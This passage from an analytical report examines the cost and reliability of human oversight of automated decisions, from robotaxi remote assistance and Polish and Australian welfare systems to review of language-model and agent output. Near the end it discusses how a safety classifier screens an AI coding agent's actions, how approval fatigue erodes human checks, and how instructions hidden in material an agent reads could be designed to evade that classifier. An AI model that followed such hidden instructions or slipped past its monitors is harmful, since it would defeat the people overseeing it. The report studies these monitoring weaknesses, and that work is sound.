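More assistants would not help if the cars could not contact them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Companies design their cars to pull over safely without a connection, but hundreds of cars doing so at once could block the streets. Some of the stalled Waymo cars were already blocking each other. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some cars may need to be freed before others, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

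At a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not give its ratio of remote staff to operating cars or say when it would have more capacity. It had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier, but those give only an average, and the city needed to know how many people would be available for San Francisco in an emergency.

### How much cheaper oversight has become

The cost of oversight fell from €40 to €2 per vehicle-hour when companies removed the safety driver, which better vehicles made possible. Changes in wages or counting could not explain a fall this large. It is larger than in any of the cases described so far, including the 44% reduction in readings in the MASAI breast screening trial.

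The fall since 2023 is much less certain because the figures come from two different companies rather than one company at two dates, and some of the saving may come from cheaper labour. The next table shows how the result changes if half of Waymo's agents cost €10 an hour instead of €40. The €10 is an illustration, not a reported wage.

| Cost per vehicle-hour | Cruise, 20 cars per assistant | Waymo, whole fleet (43) | Waymo, moving cars (23) |
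|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at €40 | €2.00 | €0.93 | €1.74 |
| Half of staff at €10 | – | €0.58 | €1.09 |

If the whole fleet is counted, the cost falls by €1.42, and three quarters of that comes from the better ratio of vehicles to staff. If only moving cars are counted, it falls by €0.91, and more than two thirds of that comes from lower wages. The second comparison is probably fairer if Cruise counted only cars in service. Even then, the better ratio could reflect a larger pool of staff or shorter sessions as well as better software.

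Markey's office objects to the overseas staff because they do not need an American driving licence and their connection is slower, at 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for American staff. The extra tenth of a second would matter for remote driving, but it makes little difference to an assistant who needs several seconds to answer. The concern about licences is more serious, since an assistant may have to interpret local traffic rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on those rules and gives the most complex work to its American team. Markey has called for a federal investigation and is preparing a bill on where remote staff may work and what qualifications they need, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

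There is little evidence on how often remote assistants make mistakes. In one case, US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The software can refuse bad advice, but it did not do so in this case. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles, but that figure measures the whole system, not the assistants alone.

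The total cost of assistance will probably rise even if the unit cost keeps falling. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). At 43 cars per agent, a fleet of that size would need about 465 agents on duty around the clock, who would cost €163 million a year at €40 an hour. With only the original 70 agents on duty, each would have to cover about 286 cars. Expansion makes that ratio harder to reach because cars in new cities keep meeting situations they can't handle (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, August 2026).

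## Welfare and employment offices: reviews that rarely change the outcome

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into groups that qualified for different kinds of help. A counsellor could accept or change each result. A person in the wrong group got less help, and nobody counted how often that happened. These errors were harder to notice than a shortage of remote staff at a robotaxi company, where stalled cars block the street within minutes.

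The formula added up points from a table that officials had written, so it would probably not count as AI under the AI Act. But the counsellors had the same job that many deployers now give their reviewers, and researchers have studied how the counsellors did it.

### How Poland sorted the unemployed

The formula used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. The counsellor entered the rest during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and the software used the totals to recommend one of three profiles. The shares below come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), and the descriptions from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

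| Profile | Typical members | Share | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified people likely to find work soon | 2% | Some, such as training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked some skills or education | 65% | The widest range |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease or addiction | 33% | Very little in practice |

The ministry had adjusted the formula to produce groups of roughly the sizes it wanted, aiming first to put 60% of people in profile II and later 70%. It did not test whether the profiles matched people's needs, so even a careful counsellor had no clear standard for calling a result wrong.

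People could not appeal against their profile or see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and some did not know they had a profile. The counsellor was therefore their main protection against a mistake.

### Why counsellors changed so few profiles

Counsellors rarely used their power to change a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Later research found a higher share of changed profiles, though still below 4%.

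Counsellors could accept the software's profile without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Counsellors had little time to deliberate. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, enough to fill a whole working day. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

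The training did not help much either. The ministry's handbook said counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match their answers. It also advised them to hide the list of possible answers in case people cheated. Counsellors therefore learned to use overrides against dishonest applicants, but they also needed to know where the formula itself went wrong.

The 0.58% nevertheless understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they could change the answers instead of the profile. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people with no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" for those with poor hygiene. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. An auditor who looked only at overrides would have missed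 these decisions.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes.

GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, persuaded the Human Rights Commissioner to take the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the tool could use. The ruling led the government to abolish profiling the next year, whereas counsellors had corrected only individual cases, if any. The ruling concerned legal procedure, so it did not settle whether the counsellors'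 review was good enough.

### Robodebt

Polish counsellors had a power to check that they hardly used. In Australia, the government automated a check that staff had been making.

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Previously, staff investigated mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payslips, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the agency automated most of this work in 2016, it sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

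The letters asked people to explain the difference. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but if people did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, the software spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 (Australian dollars) a fortnight for half the year, and earned nothing and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the earnings across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The software would calculate a debt of A$5,850, even though the person owed nothing.

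In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and it announced refunds the following year. The debt figures in the next table come from the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving the first settlement.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings expected in the 2015 budget, over five years | 1,700 |
| Debts unlawfully raised against about 433,000 people | at least 1,763 |
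| Part of those debts that people had paid | 751 |
| First settlement, agreed in 2020 | 112 |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 | 475 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | up to 73.5 |

A court approved the second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the debts, both settlements and the related costs. About A$1.76 billion of that is money the government never had a right to, so the additional expense is the roughly A$660 million for the settlements and their costs.

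The scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission that investigated it. The government had therefore lost money on the scheme even before the second settlement.

The payments are not yet complete. About 125,000 people will receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. If they shared the A$475 million equally, each would get about A$3,800 before any deductions. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to facilitate the payouts, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The company that funded the class action has gone to an appeals court over its own share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

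The additional A$660 million is about A$1,525 for each of the 433,000 people, enough to have paid for about 25 hours of staff time per person at A$60 an hour. If obtaining and checking payslips took two hours per case, doing it for everyone would have cost about A$52 million. The agency saved the wages immediately, but most of the liability came years later, under other ministers and officials.

A reviewer alone would not necessarily have prevented this. In the scheme's first year, staff still handled the cases, but they also used averaging when people did not reply, so they raised the same kind of unlawful debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. A reviewer told to apply the rule would have confirmed the debt in the example above. To prevent it, the reviewer would have needed time to obtain the payslips and authority to cancel the debt without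 them, or someone more senior would have had to stop the scheme.

### Do reviewers correct algorithms?

Both cases are consistent with *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people are mostly unable to recognise and correct bad recommendations, which the policies expect them to do. He also argues that the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms, because someone is supposedly watching, and that this person may then get the blame.

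Green instead proposes institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system.

Evidence from courts shows that people do not always defer to an algorithm. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The law made release without a money payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned towards their old habits over the following years.

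The judges were not obviously wrong to do so, because missed court dates and crimes before trial had increased. Stevenson compared one state before and after a law, so other changes may also have contributed. But the study shows why a deployer should not rely on first-year measurements.

Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges both had to explain any disagreement with the computer, but only the judges disagreed often. The most likely reason is that judges have secure authority over their cases, while a counsellor with five minutes and a nervous supervisor has much less reason to disagree.

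An experiment in Swiss job centres also suggests that supervisors matter. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 newly registered jobseekers in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. Caseworkers first estimated how long each person would be unemployed. The software also made a prediction for everyone, but displayed it in only a random half of cases. The aim was to direct more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

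Caseworkers did roughly the opposite. When the software predicted that someone would find work within 90 days, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. There was no comparable increase for people predicted to be unemployed for a long time. Sanctions, places on programmes and the number of job applications required hardly changed.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If the software predicts 60 days of unemployment and the person is still out of work after 120, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little, whereas a bad result would surprise nobody after a prediction of 300 days. This explanation fits the data better than a general preference for easy cases, because caseworkers who did not see predictions showed no such preference. But the experiment did not vary how closely supervisors watched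 caseworkers, so it could not test the explanation directly.

The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Caseworkers would often have been sensible to ignore the software, and their estimates changed little after they saw its predictions. They seem to have reacted less to the content of the predictions than to how the predictions might make them look.

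The Swiss study measured effort, not whether caseworkers corrected wrong decisions. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) comes closer to measuring that, using 130,705 decisions by 892 Swedish caseworkers in 2022. An algorithm recommended either a support programme or an independent job search, and the caseworker decided after a remote meeting. The booking system assigned people to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers fairly even though this was not an experiment.

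The algorithm was mediocre, with an accuracy of 68% against 57% for random guessing, but caseworkers made the results slightly worse on average. If programmes go to those who need them most, the people left to search alone should be the ones most likely to find work. Rambjer estimates that this group's employment rate would have been 1.3 percentage points higher if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers also reduced employment overall when they departed from its advice.

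Some caseworkers may have had other aims, such as giving a place to someone who would benefit from it more. Caseworkers also needed a committee's approval for certain changes. Some of the best 20% were probably just lucky that year, so an office could not safely let only them override.

These results support Green's view that adding a person does not reliably improve decisions. It sometimes does, though, as at the child-protection hotline described earlier. Rambjer also cites research in social services in which people and an algorithm did better together.

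### What better review would add to the wage bill

One reply to Green is that reviewers often fail because their jobs are badly designed. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations, such as automation bias, and neglected their working conditions. From the Polish case, it identifies four kinds of influence on reviewers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

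A hypothetical employment service has 400 counsellors, each of whom profiles 250 people a year. If counsellors are paid €40 an hour and spend five minutes on each review, reviewing all 100,000 profiles costs about €333,000 a year. Their total pay is €25.6 million a year, assuming each works 1,600 hours.

The service could start by removing the obstacles that Polish counsellors faced. Like the recruiting company described earlier, it could ask for a short reason for every decision, which takes 30 seconds per case, and give each counsellor two days' training on the formula's known mistakes. Both measures together would cost €289,000 in the first year. If a tenth of the counsellors are new each year after that, the annual training cost would fall from €256,000 to about €26,000.

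Counsellors would also need review time that managers cannot fill with other work. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, notes that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. If nobody budgets for the new tasks, staff have to fit them around their existing work. Raising the time per profile from five minutes to 15 costs €667,000 a year and requires about ten more full-time staff. That is a lot compared with the present cost of review, but only 2.6% of the counsellors' pay. The Swedish results suggest that more time may not help much, because those caseworkers met each jobseeker and still did worse than the algorithm.

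Under institutional review, a team of four could instead test the formula against counsellors' unaided decisions before it goes into use, check its legal basis and repeat the test every year. Their pay would be €256,000, and it would hardly rise if the number of profiles doubled. But the team would need the power to stop the system. The government had legal advice on Robodebt in 2014 and went ahead anyway.

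In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on how a system's professional users relate to one another, to its developers and to the people their decisions affect. This theory has not been tested as a programme, but it suggests some inexpensive measures. Counsellors could discuss difficult cases for an hour a month, forty of them could spend two days a year with the developers, and in each interview the counsellor could take a minute to show the person the recorded answers. These measures would cost about €284,000 a year.

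The last of these measures looks particularly good value. A homeless person who saw "too much competition" on the screen could object immediately. Robodebt, by contrast, required people to disprove a debt with payslips from years before. This moved the work of checking from paid staff to the people under suspicion, so its cost no longer appeared in the agency's budget.

| Measure | Extra hours, first year | Extra cost, first year | What makes the cost grow |
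|---|---|---|---|
| Better work design | 7,233 | €289,000 | Mostly new staff |
| Protected time | 16,667 | €667,000 | Number of profiles |
| Institutional review | 6,400 | €256,000 | Number of systems |
| Relations around the system | 7,107 | €284,000 | Number of staff and profiles |
| Total | 37,407 | €1,496,000 | |

The whole package would raise the cost of review from €3.33 to about €18 per profile and add 5.8% to the counsellors' pay. If a wrong profile costs €500 in lost help and longer unemployment, the package would need to produce about 3,000 more correct profiles a year to pay for itself. That is 3% of all cases, about five times the share that Polish counsellors changed in the early figures.

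Paying for the institutional review first would make sense, because its tests could show whether the other measures are worth the money. If the formula were wrong in 1% of cases, there would be fewer than 3,000 profiles to correct, even if counsellors caught every error. If it were wrong in 20%, the service might do better to replace the formula than to pay 400 people to correct its results.

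## Language models and agents: how much output a person must check

A counsellor in a Polish job centre checked one profile per person. A language model, which generates text in response to instructions, can summarise a contract or compare four investment funds within seconds, and each result may contain dozens of statements that could be wrong. Banks and insurers that use these models can have people check everything, or they can use triage, as some breast screening programmes do, usually selecting what people check based on the model's own confidence estimates.

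### Six tasks from a regulated firm

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking remains when language models do the paperwork of a financial firm. The study used six tasks:

- copying twelve details, such as the management fee, from a fund's offering document;
- comparing the names in an application with a list of 36 entries that included near-misses, such as "Ltd" for "Limited";
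- checking whether an account's closing balance follows from 15 to 24 transactions and, if not, finding the difference;
- classifying a client under EU investment rules;
- summarising a long filing in under 400 words, with a source for each claim;
- comparing fees and withdrawal terms across four filings.

Four models did each task with three versions of the tool. The plain version only did the task. The second also had to quote its source and give a confidence level for each answer, and to decline to answer if the document did not contain the answer. The third did the same, then checked its output against the source and corrected it. Each combination ran three times, which gave Ahuja 5,093 answers to score.

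The error limit allowed at most 1% of answers to be wrong after review. Reviewers would start with the answers with the lowest confidence and stop at a confidence threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| | Plain | Sources and confidence | Self-verification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before review | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Share a person must review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
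| Same share, estimated with hindsight | 37.5% | 40% | 47% |
| Tests that stayed within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average processing time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

Requiring sources and confidence levels halved the share of output a person had to check, without making the tool more accurate. If a firm produces 100,000 answers a year and each takes two minutes to check at €40 an hour, its yearly review cost falls from €133,000 to about €65,000.

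Self-verification saves another €7,000 but nearly doubles the processing time. It breaks the error limit, and the version with sources and confidence levels also did so in three of 20 tests, although Ahuja describes self-verification as the only version that does. The two versions therefore differ little in this respect. A firm that treats 1% as a hard limit would need a safety margin to rely on either.

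The figure for the plain tool is 100% because Ahuja's method sends every answer to a person when there are no confidence levels to rank them by. A firm could still divide the work by task, since every model copied the fund details without error, while accuracy on the account balances averaged only 80%. If the firm checked about 300 copied details and found no errors, it would have 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. It could then check only a sample of the copied details and keep reviewing every balance.

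Real documents would probably need more review than the ones in this study, because Ahuja generated the documents for the first four tasks by computer and they were tidier than real ones. On summaries of real filings, the models' confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The answer key also had a mistake, so two models lost marks for classifying a client correctly until Ahuja noticed that the results looked implausible. A firm that measures its reviewers against an answer key could make the same mistake.

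### Why hindsight makes review look cheap

Ahuja found that estimates made with hindsight understated the review burden. People would have to review 100% of the plain tool's output, about 2.7 times the 37.5% that would have been enough if someone had known all the errors in advance.

If a model makes almost no mistakes on a task, it turns out that nobody needed to check its output. If 9 of the 24 combinations of task and model needed full review and the other 15 needed none, the share to review would be 37.5%. But the firm does not know beforehand which 15 need none, so a budget based on that share would set aside €50,000 for reviews that cost €133,000.

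The gap is much smaller for the tool with sources and confidence levels, where people reviewed 49% of the answers and 40% would have been enough to keep within the limit. With self-verification, people reviewed 44%, but keeping within the limit would have taken 47%. On average, its thresholds sent too few answers to a person, which fits with the four tests that exceeded the limit.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

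Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a stricter way to set a threshold. They work mostly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 patient cases. One question, for example, was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. The procedure has four steps:

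1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, calculate for each possible threshold how reliable the combination of system and reviewers would be.
3. Choose the threshold that needs the fewest reviews and still beats the target by a safety margin of five percentage points.
4. Fix that threshold and apply it to the second half. The system passes only if its reliability still meets the target after allowing for chance.

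The calculation in the second step is

reliability = (1 − r) × a + r × h

where r is the review share, a is the accuracy of the answers that nobody reviews, and h is the accuracy of those that somebody does. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%.

This test compared the two systems mentioned near the start, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. They were almost equally accurate, but to meet a target of 76%, Claude needed 29.6% of its work reviewed and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. In the formula, the difference comes from the accuracy of the answers that nobody reviewed, which was about 84% for Claude and 78% for GPT-5.4. Claude's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, so reviewers could skip more of its work.

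With the safety margin, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed on the second half, compared with only 46% without it. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with review of 10.9% of cases, but it failed because it passed so narrowly that the result could have been luck. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that was good enough meant reviewing every case.

A target of 76% allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong, which few hospitals would accept. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This result follows partly from the method, because 85% plus the five-point margin is 90%, the accuracy assumed for the reviewers. A deployer with better reviewers could set a higher target, but it would first have to measure their accuracy.

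### When the model or the cases change

A confidence threshold for human review can fail after an update that makes the model more accurate. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 answers and decides that people will check every answer below 95% confidence. For simplicity, assume the reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. The bank then installs a new version of the model.

| Stated confidence | Answers, old version | Errors | Answers, new version | Errors |
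|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 3 | 900 | 20 |
| 80–94% | 250 | 15 | 70 | 10 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 42 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 40 |

The new version makes a third fewer errors, and the share of answers that people review falls from 40% to 10%. But the errors that reach customers rise from 3 to 20 per 1,000 answers, because a larger share of the new version's errors have high confidence scores. A manager who tracked only accuracy and review costs would miss this increase and consider the update a success.

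New kinds of cases can have the same effect without an update. If the bank starts to receive contracts in an unfamiliar format and the old version is wrong in 3% of its most confident answers instead of 0.5%, 18 errors per 1,000 get through.

The bank can detect both problems by checking a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept without review. A sample of 300 should contain one or two errors with the old version and about seven with the new one. Checking the sample at two minutes per answer takes ten hours and costs €400.

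A model's confidence levels can make this sampling slightly more efficient even when they don't match how often its answers are correct. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped one model's answers by confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 checked answers, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most of the checked answers then came from small groups.

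Chatrath and colleagues treat a threshold as valid only for a particular version of the system and a particular kind of case. If the model, its tools or the cases change, the deployer has to run the test again. If preparing the right answer takes ten minutes per case, a test with 750 new cases costs €5,000. Repeating it every month would cost €60,000 a year, almost as much as the €65,000 it would cost to review Ahuja's second tool. The deployer can reuse old cases when only the model changes, but they become a weaker test once staff have adjusted the system to do well on them.

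### Checking an agent's finished work

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as searching websites, filling in forms and running code, so its reviewer has to judge those actions as well as the final answer. Agents usually log their steps for this purpose. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors using such logs. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an experimental tool in which an agent operates a web browser.

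In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Many participants found the log long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

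The second study replaced live supervision with finished answers and tried three ways to summarise the agent's work.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart shows only the agent's plan, so it doesn't reveal when an agent follows a sensible plan but misreads a price.

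In the third study, the researchers compared the original interface with a new one that linked a checklist to the full log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original interface and 37 of 48 with the new one. The study's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

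With the new interface, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. This lowered t, the time per review, but the quality of review stayed about the same. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in that decision rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had only 12 participants and a suggested limit of five minutes per answer, so it may have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

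These figures also suggest that catching each error will cost more as agents improve. With the new interface, checking 1,000 answers takes about 61 hours and costs €2,460. If 100 of the answers are wrong and reviewers catch 54% of them, each caught error costs about €45. If a better agent gets only ten wrong, each caught error costs about €455 at the same catch rate, and reviewers may well catch a smaller share when errors are so rare.

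### Approving each action

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, instead of waiting to check the finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that repeated approvals lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

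Users approved 93% of these requests, according to company data reported in Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*. A later figure was 97%, according to the software website Hyrax. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is ambiguous, because most commands a programming agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval.

An experiment with a known right answer is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which the agent proposed a dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that only 13.6% of the testers caught it. An automatic classifier, a program that judges whether each action looks harmful, caught 89%. Hyrax reports that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

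Anthropic was testing its own product. Its testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk, and the catch rate in ordinary work could be considerably higher than 13.6%. But it is harder to attribute the fall in the catch rate during a session to low stakes, since the testers had little at stake from the beginning.

Approval turns into a habit partly because it is almost always the right answer. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a user who approves everything without reading is right 99.8% of the time and saves several seconds on each request. The user also wants the agent to finish the job, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the same person has to pursue the goal and act as the safety check. It also says that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to careful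 thought in the middle of a task.

A single command may also contain too little information for a person to judge it. Deleting a folder is harmless unless it holds the only copy of something, which the request may not mention. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with one meaningful decision than with many small ones.

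Time pressure makes the habit worse. Suppose a programmer runs five agents and each asks for approval 40 times an hour. Reading each request for 15 seconds takes 50 minutes of every hour, leaving little time for anything else. At three seconds per request, it takes ten minutes. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article by Vorwerck, calls this kind of review a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

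Users seem to move away from approving each action as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises a study in which new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They were moving from an in-the-loop design to an on-the-loop one. The extra interruptions may mean that they supervised better, but the study's figures don't measure how many errors they missed, and people who use an agent that often may differ from beginners in other ways.

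Anthropic has made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, but according to Hyrax, large companies on the enterprise plan still have to turn it on. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Unlike an accident, such an attack can be designed to get past the classifier.

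### Does machine output outgrow human review?

If each person can check only so much, the cost of oversight might rise for as long as AI keeps producing more. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this idea. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. In simplified form,

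cost of verification = wage × time until the result is known ÷ reviewer's experience

Some work is easy to verify. A programmer can test new code and know within minutes whether it passed. But a company may need years to find out whether a business strategy was good, and until then a bad strategy can look as convincing as a good one.

A firm checks an output only if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend, which depends on how much of the loss from an error it bears. When the loss falls on customers or the public, the firm has a reason to skip the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect stricter liability to increase checking. They also expect firms to move from checking everything to sampling and triage, because the supply of experts can't keep up with the supply of machines.

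The paper gives two reasons why reviewers may become scarcer. People usually learn to check work by first doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over the junior work. Experts who correct an AI system also produce the training data that helps it replace them. If either effect is strong, the hourly cost of a competent reviewer, w, will rise.

The theory is not backed by data and gives little indication of how quickly any particular deployer would run out of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) provides simple arithmetic for the load on reviewers, which corresponds to N × r × t, the hours of review in the cost formula. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload and requires no new staff.

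The result depends on whether the share of output that a person reviews can keep falling. If output grows by 30% a year, the share has to fall by 23% a year to keep the number of reviews constant. From 100%, it would have to reach 27% after five years and 7% after ten. A single design change brought the share below half for Ahuja's tools, so the first few years look feasible. Reaching 7% would require confidence levels that identify errors much better than those tested by Ahuja or by Chatrath and colleagues.

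### The case that compliance gets cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to reduce the cost of complying with the law. They say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that future agents will do much of the paperwork. Agents could test other AI systems for flaws, watch for incidents, write the reports that regulators require, track changes in the law and train employees.

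One proposal is for some laws to take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Small companies would then avoid costs that only large ones can afford.

Most of the tasks on their list belong in F, the fixed cost. In the example near the start, a deployer with 400,000 outputs a year spent €200,000 on fixed costs and €640,000 on reviews. If AI cut the fixed costs by 80%, the total would fall from €840,000 to €680,000, a 19% saving. That is worth having, but review costs would still grow with the number of outputs.

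O'Keefe and Frazier's argument is therefore largely compatible with that of Catalini and colleagues, since preparing documents can get cheaper while checking decisions does not. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that AI can't automate tasks that require human input, or waiting periods set by law. The two papers differ on whether AI can take over the checking. That depends on whether an AI checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks, and on whether its checks meet the legal requirements.

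### AI that checks AI

Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 answers wrong, and a second AI system catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 50 errors remain. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker misses all 250 of those and 25 of the others, so 275 remain. A person reading the checker's report would be almost as reassured in the second case. Catalini and colleagues warn about this kind of false confidence.

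Choi and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could reduce the human work needed to measure another model's accuracy. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. People still had to check some answers to learn how often each judge was wrong. On a set of text questions, the judge saved human work in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On questions that included images, it saved no work.

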